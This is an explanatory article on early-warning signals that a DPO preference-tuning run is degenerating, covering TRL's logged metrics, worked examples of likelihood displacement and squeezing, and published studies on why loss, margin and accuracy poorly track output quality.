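# Early-Warning Signals That a Preference-Tuning Run Is Degenerating

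## What does a preference-tuning run record, and when is it degenerating?

Preference tuning is one of the last stages in training a language model. A developer further trains a model that can already follow instructions on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better and one marked worse, so that its own answers become more like the better ones. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the best-known form of preference tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer chooses all the pairs before training starts and the model generates no answers during training, a setup called offline training.

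Offline training takes little compute, but its logs may not show that a model is getting worse. The training program prints a dozen or so numbers every few steps, and the ones about the model measure how it scores existing text. Those numbers can improve while the model begins to repeat itself, pad its answers or get worse at arithmetic. Which measurements would give warning depends on which numbers the program prints, and that depends on the loss.

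### Pairs, a reference model and a loss

A preference pair is a prompt with a chosen answer and a rejected one. In most popular datasets, a strong model now judges the answers. UltraFeedback, an early example, has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, all rated by GPT-4. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) chose the answer with the highest mean rating and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, partly to keep the task from getting too easy. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took chosen answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from another Qwen model with 0.6 billion. In all these cases, the model being trained may have written neither answer.

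The run uses two copies of that model. Training updates one copy, the policy, at every step. The other, the reference model, stays frozen as it was at the start, normally straight after SFT, and is the baseline for measuring how far the policy has moved.

DPO grew out of an older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The policy then writes answers, and training pushes it towards those that score well, with a penalty for straying from the reference model:

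$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here r(x,y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution is from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Solving this formula for the reward shows that r equals β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

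The standard statistical model of preferences, due to Bradley and Terry, supplies the last step. In it, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, through the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Both answers share a prompt, so the prompt-only term cancels, and what remains is a loss that a program can compute directly from the two models' probabilities for the chosen answer y_c and the rejected answer y_r:

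$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big), \qquad \Delta_c = \log \pi(y_c\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)$$

Δ_c is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for the chosen answer, and Δ_r is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The trainer averages the loss over the pairs and uses no reward model or sampling.

In RLHF, the trainer can estimate the KL penalty from the policy's own answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint in DPO as only implicit in the use of the reference model. No term in the DPO loss measures how far the policy's own answers have drifted. The function σ also approaches one but never reaches it, so widening the gap for any single pair always lowers that pair's loss.

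Each training step is meant to raise the chosen answer's log-probability and lower the rejected one's. The step's weight is large when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the gap in favor of the chosen answer grows. When they introduced the method, Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for the DPO program in the open-source library TRL, lists fifteen settings for the loss. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, whereas IPO aims for a fixed gap. The hinge loss from SLiC drops to zero for a pair once its margin passes a threshold. The SimPO-style setting keeps DPO's logistic form but divides by the number of tokens to counter a bias towards length.

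The largest laboratories do not put most of their computing power into offline preference tuning. Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training and reinforcement learning grow from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, with reinforcement learning accounting for most of the shift. Preference tuning is still one of the three standard post-training methods, along with SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B were all trained with DPO or a variant of it. Hugging Face's March 2026 release announcement, *TRL v1.0*, puts DPO in the library's stable core and reports 3 million downloads a month for the library as a whole. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a recent tool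 from the company Liquid AI, Antidoom, which extends the DPO trainer to stop models from falling into repetition loops.

### What the trainer logs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is very small, so programs use its natural logarithm, the log-probability, measured in nats. A hundred-token answer with a log-probability of −120 nats has probability e^−120. That is an average of −1.2 nats per token, or a typical probability of about 0.30 for each.

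From the log-probabilities TRL computes everything else that matters here:

- The chosen reward is beta times the policy's log-probability of the chosen answer minus the reference model's. The rejected reward is the same for the rejected answer. Both are "implicit" rewards, since no reward model has scored anything.
- The margin is the chosen reward minus the rejected reward.
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen reward is the higher of the two.
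- The loss for one pair is log(1 + e^−margin).

TRL also logs the size of the gradient, the logits (the raw scores that are converted into probabilities), and how often the policy's top prediction for the next token matches the chosen answer.

The word "reward" misleads people. In the forum thread *DPO*, a user reports chosen rewards of +15 and rejected rewards of −35, and asks what they mean if they are not probabilities. Each reward is the difference between an answer's log-probability under the trained model and under the reference model, multiplied by beta. At TRL's default beta of 0.1, such a run would have raised the log-probability of the chosen answers by 150 nats relative to the reference model and lowered that of the rejected ones by 350 nats, which are very large changes.

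Log-probabilities can also be misread, because a program may sum them over an answer's tokens or average them per token. Hugging Face describes the logged figure as an average over the answer's tokens, which could be read as a per-token mean. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, the model card for the system that Tunstall and colleagues trained, contains the full record of the run, with beta at 0.1. From the first row to the last, the chosen log-probability falls by 45.6 nats and the chosen reward by 4.56, exactly a tenth as much. The logged log-probabilities are therefore sums over whole answers, averaged over the pairs. Readers can run the same check on their own logs.

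By default, TRL does not evaluate on held-out pairs. Unless the developer switches evaluation on, every figure comes from the pairs the model is training on.

### One pair, worked through

The table follows a single preference pair through two hypothetical runs with beta at 0.1. The policy and the reference model start out identical, and both assign a log-probability, summed over tokens, of −120 nats to the chosen answer and −110 to the rejected one.

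| Quantity | Start | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-probability (summed) | −120 | −135 | −105 |
| Rejected log-probability (summed) | −110 | −160 | −130 |
| Chosen reward | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Rejected reward | 0 | −5.0 | −2.0 |
| Margin | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Counts as accurate | no (a tie) | yes | yes |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

In run A the chosen reward is 0.1 × (−135 + 120) = −1.5, the rejected reward is 0.1 × (−160 + 110) = −5.0, and the margin is 3.5. The loss has dropped from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to 0.030. The chosen answer, which the developer wanted to make more likely, has lost 15 nats and is now about 3.3 million (e^15) times less likely than before training, even though every summary figure looks good.

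Run B reaches the same loss, margin and accuracy by making the chosen answer more likely. The runs differ in their log-probabilities and in the two separate rewards, so a developer who plots only the loss, margin and accuracy cannot tell which run they have.

Run A does not prove damage, though. If the chosen answer is a hundred tokens long, its typical per-token probability fell from 0.30 to 0.26, which is much less alarming than a 3.3-million-fold drop in the probability of the whole answer. The model was never going to write that exact text anyway. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so when both answers in a pair become less likely, others become more likely. Those others may be better phrasings of the same thing or gibberish, and the table doesn't show which. Lambert calls this double fall one of DPO's core issues and says nobody knows its exact effect in practice.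 Researchers call the fall in the chosen answer's probability likelihood displacement.

### What teacher forcing gives, and what needs generation

All these quantities come from teacher forcing, in which the program feeds the model a finished text and records the probability of each token given the true text before it. One pass through the network gives the probabilities for every position. Training already requires that pass, so further measurements on the same text add almost no computation.

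Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the possible next tokens. It is calculated as −Σ p log p and averaged over positions. If four tokens share the probability equally, the entropy is 1.39 nats. If one of them has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is 0.17 nats. Top-k mass, a cruder measure, is the total probability of the k most likely tokens. With k = 1, it is 0.25 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. Hugging Face now logs entropy. An older edition of its *DPO Trainer* lists only the two rewards, the margin and the accuracy, so users of older versions have to add entropy themselves. Top-k mass is still not on the list, but users can compute it with a few lines of code.

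The KL divergence takes more care. Written out, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

and the average runs over answers that the policy itself writes. It is tempting to take the same log-ratio on the dataset's answers, since the trainer already has it, but that is a different quantity. In run A the log-ratios are −15 and −50, and a true KL divergence can never fall below zero. There is a halfway measure. At each position of an existing text a program can compare the two models' full next-token distributions and compute the exact divergence there, with no sampling, though only for contexts that occur in the dataset. This needs the reference model in memory. TRL has an option that saves memory by storing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, and a developer who uses it no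 longer has the full distributions to compare.

Measuring the full KL divergence and collecting text samples both require the policy to generate. Generation is slow because tokens are produced one at a time, but it is the only way to see how the model continues from its own output. Under teacher forcing, a model that tends to loop always gets the true text as context, so the context never contains the repeated sentence that would trigger the next repetition.

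TRL does not log generated text unless the developer attaches an extra component called a callback. Hugging Face's *Callbacks* documents two, both of which take little effort to set up. One logs the policy's answers to a set of prompts at fixed intervals. The other also accepts scoring functions, so a developer can use it to measure length or count repeated phrases at each evaluation.

Few built-in warnings exist. In the TRL v1.0 announcement, Hugging Face admits that training is "still too often driven by vibes" and plans for TRL to detect automatically when a policy is collapsing or drifting. The three sample warnings cover GPU memory and two reinforcement learning quantities, and none would fire on a degenerating DPO run.

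### When a run is degenerating

A run is degenerating when the model's output gets worse by an independent measure while the training objective keeps improving. This definition excludes failures that are obvious from the training log, such as an exploding loss. A measure is independent if it plays no part in the loss. Examples include human judgement, unit tests, exam benchmarks and a count of repeated phrases. "Worse" means worse than a baseline, which is either the SFT model or an earlier checkpoint of the same run.

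The older edition of the TRL manual shows why the definition cannot rest on the log alone. In it, Hugging Face tells users that a rising margin indicates that the model is improving and giving better responses. Directly below is a sample from the model trained in the tutorial. When asked what Hugging Face is, the model starts the same sentence three times, breaking off the first two times. It is unclear whether preference tuning caused this, because the model has only half a billion parameters and the page doesn't include the starting model's answer for comparison.

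Zephyr is the opposite case, because its log looks bad but the model was good. In the log that Hugging Face published, the loss on the training pairs ended at about 0.005. The loss on held-out pairs reached its low of 0.50 within the first quarter of the first pass through the data and ended at 0.75, worse than the 0.693 of a policy that has not changed from its starting point. The chosen log-probability fell from −254 to −299. Yet the model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a chat test graded by GPT-4, against 6.64 for a model with one pass of SFT and no preference tuning, and at release it ranked highest among chat models of its size. Tunstall and colleagues saw perfect accuracy on the training pairs after one pass and still got their best model after three. Further DPO lowered the scores only when the SFT stage had run longer than one pass. By the definition above, and judging by chat quality,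 the Zephyr run overfit its pairs without degenerating.

That verdict depends on GPT-4, which graded the chat tests and had also rated the answers that went into the training pairs. The grading was therefore only partly independent of the training data. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that such a grader favours models distilled from it, as well as long answers that may be wrong.

Degeneration takes several forms, and a check for one can miss another. The most obvious is generation collapse, in which one or a few tokens or words dominate the model's output, and reading a handful of samples is enough to spot it. A diffuse loss of fluency is harder to catch. Grammar deteriorates, word choices turn odd and sentences stop following from one another, but a repetition counter can miss all of this because no single word dominates.

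Verbose output looks healthier than either, because every sentence may be fine even when there are too many of them. Model judges tend to prefer long answers, so a win rate (the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a comparison answer) can climb as the padding grows. A developer therefore has to track length separately.

Lost skills and safeguards are the hardest failures to see because the model still writes well. It may fail at mathematics it could do before, or comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, and samples from everyday prompts will show neither problem. A chat score can even improve. Hugging Face reports that removing the built-in alignment from Zephyr's training data raised the model's MT-Bench score, but warns that the model is likely to produce problematic text when a user asks for it.

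## Do a lower loss, higher accuracy and wider margins mean a healthy run?

Lower loss, higher accuracy and wider margins usually don't mean a run is healthy. Zephyr's log looked bad while the model was good, but a single run could be a fluke. Researchers have since compared these numbers with the quality of the models' own answers across dozens of runs. They have usually found little relation, or found that better numbers went with worse answers. The numbers can still help identify some runs that are broken from the start.

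### Sixty-three combinations on Reddit summaries

A year after the original DPO paper, its lead author returned to the question with a new team in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024). They trained Pythia models, which are old and small by today's standards, to summarize Reddit posts. They used three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β, for 63 combinations. Each run made one pass through the data, and the team evaluated four intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against the ones in the dataset.

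They then plotted each model's win rate against its pairwise accuracy, calculated from the implicit rewards as in TRL. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but it disappeared among models of the same size. It arose only because larger models both fit the pairs better and wrote better summaries. A developer watching a run has already fixed the model's size, so the same-size result is the relevant one.

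The loss was no better an indicator of model quality. In the earlier stages of training, pre-training and instruction tuning, a lower loss usually goes with a better model.

In these experiments, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. This is part of the reason a loss that keeps improving can't track the win rate.

The study covers one narrow task, and its main evidence on this point is a set of scatter plots. GPT-4 is also a noisy judge, which weakens any correlation. But its judgments still showed the win rate rising and then falling, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the missing correlation.

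### How the loss can fall while the answers get worse

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: a good one, a bad one and gibberish. The preference pair contains the good and bad answers. The table shows the probability of each answer before training and after two possible runs, with β at 0.1.

| | Start | Healthy run | Damaged run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer (chosen) | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
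| Bad answer (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Gibberish (in no pair) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.589 | 0.589 |

In both runs the good answer ends up nine times as likely as the bad one, so the margin is 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.22 and the pair counts as accurate. But the damaged model writes gibberish 90% of the time. The loss is the same for both runs because no pair contains the gibberish.

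For DPO, IPO and losses like SLiC's, adding the same constant to the log-ratios of all answers to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025, *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*). Run A in the previous section had log-ratios of −15 and −50. If each fell by another 100 nats, the loss would still be 0.030. The probability lost by the two answers would go to answers outside the pair.

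*Preference learning made easy* (2025) states the objection more formally. A sound evaluation must respect both which answers people prefer and how often the model would write each one. The paper proves that, with preference data alone, only win rates of some form meet both conditions. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fails the second because every pair counts equally, however likely the model is to write its answers. In datasets such as UltraFeedback, other models wrote the answers, so this problem exists before training begins.

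The healthy run in the table has the same loss as the degenerating one, so none of this shows that a falling loss causes damage. Whether a run degenerates depends on how the network generalizes from the pairs to everything else it might write.

### Two measurements called accuracy

TRL's pairwise accuracy is relative to the reference model. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied a stricter measure called ranking accuracy, which checks whether the policy itself gives the chosen answer the higher probability. They consider this more important in practice because a deployed model samples from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model.

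TRL can count a pair as accurate even when the policy is more likely to produce the rejected answer. The example pair in the previous section started with log-probabilities of −120 for the chosen answer and −110 for the rejected one. If training moves them to −121 and −115, the chosen reward is −0.1 and the rejected reward is −0.5, so TRL counts the pair as accurate. But the policy still makes the rejected answer about 400 times as likely as the chosen one.

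Well-known models do badly on the stricter measure. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of human preferences, Zephyr ranked 42% of pairs correctly, or 54% after dividing each log-probability by the answer's length. Llama 2 Chat scored 40% and 53%, where random guessing would score 50%. Both were respected chat models in their day, so low ranking accuracy doesn't mean a model is bad.

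Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the reference model, which often ranks the pair wrongly to begin with. They derive what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of people prefer the chosen answer, then at the optimum

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With α at three quarters and β at 0.1, the last factor is 3^10, or about 59,000, so perfect training could overturn a mistaken preference in the reference model of up to 11 nats. Under this formula, Zephyr's ranking accuracy should have been about 99% for a typical β, but it was 42%. Actual training falls short partly because DPO's steps shrink as the margin grows. Reversing a gap of 50 nats at this β requires a margin above 5, and by then the weight on the pair is below 1%. In practice, DPO rarely flips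 a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly.

The most important finding for monitoring is that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together early in training, while the policy is still close to the reference model, but move in opposite directions once the policy has moved too far from it. Rising accuracy is therefore a mildly good sign at the start of a run and possibly a bad one later. The accuracy curve doesn't show when this change happens, so a developer also needs some measure of the policy's distance from the reference model.

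This may also help explain why the scatter plots from the Reddit experiments show no clear pattern. If a relation is positive early and negative late, pooling the checkpoints can cancel it out. This explanation is tentative because the two teams measured different kinds of accuracy.

### Seventeen runs in which better ranking went with worse answers

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback in 17 ways. Their losses included ordinary DPO, SimPO, and a ranking loss that averages log-probabilities per token. Some runs added terms meant to keep the model from collapsing. They had each trained model answer 300 held-out prompts and used two public reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM, to compare its answers with the base model's.

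The better a run ranked held-out pairs, the less often the reward models preferred its answers. The rank correlation was −0.78 for Skywork and −0.79 for ArmoRM, where −1 means exactly opposite orderings. Five of the runs show the pattern. Runs here normally make three passes over the pairs, and the base model's accuracy is 0.60.

| Run | Held-out accuracy | Win rate (Skywork) | Win rate (ArmoRM) |
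|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, normal budget | 0.63 | 68% | 67% |
| DPO, triple budget | 0.64 | 66% | 65% |
| Per-token ranking loss, normal budget | 0.68 | 25% | 6% |
| SimPO, normal budget | 0.67 | 7% | 3% |
| SimPO on all weights, triple budget | 0.76 | 7% | 4% |

Li and colleagues also measured how much probability stays on the ten tokens that the base model ranked highest at each position. This quantity tracked the win rates much better, with correlations of +0.74 and +0.87. Their results table defines it more narrowly, as the share of the probability displaced by training that lands on those ten tokens. Teacher forcing is enough to measure it.

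The correlation with accuracy mostly reflects a difference between kinds of training. Six runs have accuracies of 0.63 to 0.66 and win 52% to 68% of comparisons under Skywork, while the other eleven have accuracies of 0.67 to 0.76 and win 6% to 26%. The runs that push hardest on the ranking have the highest accuracy and produce the worst writing. Among the eleven higher-accuracy runs, however, the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is only about −0.3 for Skywork and −0.2 for ArmoRM, so the result doesn't show that each extra point of accuracy lowers quality by a few points.

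This also isn't quite the accuracy that TRL logs. TRL's measure is relative to the base model, so the base model itself would tie on every pair and could not score 0.60. Li and colleagues rank answers by the model's own log-probability per token, which is closer to the length-adjusted version of ranking accuracy. DPO doesn't train for that directly, so its low score is unsurprising.

All 17 runs also started from the same base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas most developers start from an SFT model. Li and colleagues tested an SFT starting point separately, using SimPO with its inventors' settings and their public SFT version of Llama-3-8B. After three passes over the data, held-out accuracy had risen from 0.62 to 0.67, and the reward models scored the new model's answers higher than the SFT model's on 63% to 65% of prompts. After nine passes, accuracy had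 risen to 0.75, but this win rate had fallen to 33% or 34%.

That pair of runs is more convincing than the 17-run correlation because the two runs share a loss function, data and starting model, and differ only in the length of training (with its learning-rate schedule). Few developers would train for nine passes, though. Ordinary DPO from the base model also performed well after nine passes, as the table shows, so the evidence here is strongest against losses that average over tokens.

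The most extreme example comes from a different dataset, made up of ranked answers about driving. Llama-2-7B, trained with the per-token loss, ranked the best answer first on 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. By then, 96% of the samples it generated were degenerate, and nearly all of those repeated a single meaningless token.

### Choosing a checkpoint

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found that choosing the DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data selects the wrong one. Developers usually save several checkpoints, and in most of machine learning they choose among them by this rule.

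They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter SFT versions of Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3.1, and the 34-billion-parameter chat model Yi, on UltraFeedback. They tracked the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of instructions where a model judges the responses. In every case DPO's win rate rose over the first few passes and then dropped sharply. In the training curves they show, the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was not the best one, and higher loss went with better win rates.

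An example shows how that can happen. Suppose the policy orders 75% of held-out pairs correctly and the rest wrongly, always by the same margin. With a margin of 1.1, the average loss is 0.56. If the margin grows to 3 and no pair changes order, the loss rises to 0.80, because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. The held-out loss can therefore rise just because the policy has become overconfident about the pairs, which need not affect what it writes. This may have happened with Zephyr, whose held-out loss began rising early in a run that ended well.

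Barla and colleagues have a stake in the matter, since they propose a rival method, PEPO, that trains several small DPO models on separate parts of the data and favors answers on which they agree. TRL's callbacks make it possible to monitor the win rate during training, though this takes time and computation, so Barla and colleagues go too far when they argue that early stopping is not an option because nobody can do such monitoring.

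A second paper supports a weaker conclusion, because its loss curves come from the SFT stage instead of DPO and its results are mixed. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions using search tools, and they advise developers to choose checkpoints by task performance instead of held-out loss. On one version of the training data, the lowest loss and the highest accuracy fell on the same checkpoint, at step 600. On two others, accuracy kept improving after the loss began to rise, but only by 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points on about 1,100 questions, which could easily be chance.

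In the DPO stage, the same team saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and selected among them by accuracy on development questions rather than by held-out loss. This is sensible, but it doesn't show whether selecting by loss would have produced a worse checkpoint.

The margin is no better as a stopping rule for offline training. In the ECHO experiments on driving data, accuracy on held-out pairs leveled off within 300 to 500 steps, while the margin went on growing to three or four times its value at that point. No particular value signaled trouble. One version of the open model OLMo began to concentrate its probability on a single token at margins of 13 to 27 nats, another only at 44 to 59. (These margins are differences in log-probability per token, without β, so they are not comparable with TRL's.)

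Yet Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, did select the DPO checkpoint with the highest margin, and in their setting this makes sense. They trained very small SmolLM2 models on-policy, meaning on answers the model itself had just written. In each of 2,000 rounds, the policy wrote 128 answers, and another model, acting as an error-free judge, sorted them into 64 labeled pairs. The margin widened for a while and then fell sharply, and pairwise accuracy collapsed as well. By then the policy was writing nearly the same sentence every time, so the chosen and rejected answers were almost identical.

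This works because each new margin comes from new samples, so the margin collapses when the outputs do. In an offline run the pairs are fixed, so the differences between them stay the same whatever the model now writes. A developer could copy the method by having each checkpoint write new pairs for a reward model to label. The labels would be noisier than Cha and Cho's, so it would be worth reading some of the answers as well.

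Accuracy on fixed pairs also makes sense when the finished model's job is to rank existing answers, because accuracy on realistic candidates then directly measures how well it does that job. In one application, Tamine and colleagues use scores from trained models to pick the best of a fixed set of candidates, so the trained models don't have to generate anything.

### What the three numbers still catch

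At the first step, as in the worked example, the implicit rewards should be zero and the DPO loss 0.693, apart from small rounding errors. A clearly different value suggests a fault in the setup, such as the wrong reference checkpoint or reference log-probabilities calculated from differently formatted text.

If the loss is still near 0.693 after several hundred steps, with the margin near zero and accuracy near one half, the run is learning nothing. The learning rate may be far too low, the weights may be frozen by mistake, or the two answers in each pair may be nearly the same. Numerical failure is also easy to see, because the loss or the gradient jumps to an enormous value or the program prints "nan" (not a number).

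If a script swaps the chosen and rejected answers throughout the training set, the policy learns to prefer the worse answers, yet its training loss, accuracy and margin improve just as they would in a correct run. Accuracy on held-out pairs should fall below one half, but only if their labels are correct. If the same script prepared both sets, the held-out metrics look excellent too. Evaluating on a few dozen hand-checked pairs avoids this problem.

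A smaller share of wrong labels is harder to detect. If 10% of the held-out pairs have their labels reversed at random, a model that orders every pair correctly will score only 90%. Training accuracy can still reach 100%, because a large model can memorize the wrong labels too. Plotting training and held-out accuracy together takes little extra work once evaluation is on. A gap between them is a reason to inspect the data, but it isn't enough on its own to justify stopping the run.

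## Is a falling chosen log-probability a warning?

A falling chosen log-probability is weak evidence of trouble by itself. In chat and summarization, a moderate fall tends to accompany better answers, and only a large fall accompanies worse answers. In tasks with few right answers, such as calling software tools, even a small fall may be a bad sign. The chosen log-probability is still worth plotting because it distinguishes run A from run B in the first worked example.

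### Why both answers become less likely

In run A, the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely while the margin between them grew. Whether this happens depends on how much the network's internal representations of the two answers overlap.

For any answer, the gradient of its log-probability is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that log-probability fastest. Call it g_c for the chosen answer and g_r for the rejected one. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along g_c − g_r, by an amount C that combines the learning rate, β and the pair's current weight. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what such a step does to each answer, to a first approximation:

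$$\text{change in } \log\pi(y_c\mid x) \approx C\,(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r)$$

$$\text{change in } \log\pi(y_r\mid x) \approx C\,(g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2)$$

The dot product g_c·g_r measures how much a step that raises one answer's log-probability also raises the other's. It appears in both lines, so the two log-probabilities don't change independently. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

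Suppose ‖g_c‖² is 4, ‖g_r‖² is 9 and the overlap is 5. In units of C, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected answer's by 5 − 9 = −4. Both answers become less likely, but the margin grows by 3 and the loss falls. If the overlap were 2, the chosen answer would gain 2 and the rejected one would lose 7, which is what the developer wants. If the two squared lengths were swapped and the overlap were still 5, both answers would become more likely. The margin grows in all three cases because its change is C times the squared length of g_c − g_r. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer's gradient was longer, which is why both log-probabilities usually fall.

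The terms can also change sign during a run. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, tracked them while training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The chosen answer's term started positive and later turned negative, and the answer's log-probability rose slowly before falling.

Shared wording is one source of overlap. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more likely. When both answers continued with the word "sentiment", the chosen one became less likely, and a longer shared ending made it fall further. The two answers' gradients opposed each other at the word that differed but were nearly the same at some of the identical words. The chosen log-probability is therefore more likely to fall in a dataset where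 each rejected answer is a lightly edited copy of the chosen one.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probability that the chosen and rejected answers lose often goes to whatever output was already most likely. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect and attributes it to lowering answers' probabilities in the wrong way.

A training step that pushes one token down lowers that token's logit, or raw score, and raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so likely tokens gain the most. The table shows one deliberately large step for a model with four tokens.

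| Token | Start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but it raises A's by ten points and cuts B's and C's by about a third. Pushing down A instead spreads probability over the alternatives.

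Where the chosen and rejected answers first differ, they still share a context, so the upward push on the chosen token cancels the side effects of the downward push on the rejected one. After that point, their contexts differ, and training pushes down each token of the rejected answer with no upward push in the same context to offset the side effects.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured the effect in Pythia-410M, a very small model, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's published human-preference dataset. The chosen answers lost 11.9 nats of log-probability and the rejected ones lost 26.4. Unrelated answers lost 27.6 nats, slightly more than the rejected answers that DPO is meant to suppress. The sequence made up of the most likely token at each position gained 5.9 nats.

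The table also suggests why the source of the pairs matters. A rejected answer that the model would often write itself resembles token A, while one written by another model may resemble token D. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images as well as text, similarly traces squeezing to "easy" rejected answers, for which the loss is already small.

A fall in the chosen answer's log-probability does no harm if the probability goes to answers that are just as good. Razin, Malladi and colleagues coined the term likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), and they call this case benign. They call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse answers, such as ones with the opposite meaning. To see which happens, they used the simplest setting they could, in which a prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token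 whether it agreed. After a pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt, repeating this with ten different prompts for each pair of words. The table gives the average of the largest fall in each run.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred word | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
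| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The largest fall was harmless because the probability moved from "Yes" only to "yes" and to "Yes" with a space in front. In the smallest fall, "yes" became more likely even though the model was learning to prefer "No". The size of the fall therefore doesn't show whether it is dangerous.

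Razin and colleagues use geometry to explain why unexpected words gain probability. The network's last layer stores a vector for each token, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. DPO pushes the model's output in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what they share, and the remainder can point towards words with unrelated or opposite meanings.

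These results seem to conflict with the sentiment test, in which a one-word chosen answer became more likely. But Yuan and colleagues' theory of one-word answers assumes that only the last layer learns, while Razin and colleagues also let the network's internal vectors change. The sentiment test also used opposites, "Positive" and "Negative", whereas "No" and "Never" are similar in meaning. Training on one-word answers to a single prompt is very different from a normal training run, though Razin and colleagues also saw a safety-trained model refuse fewer harmful requests for the same reason.

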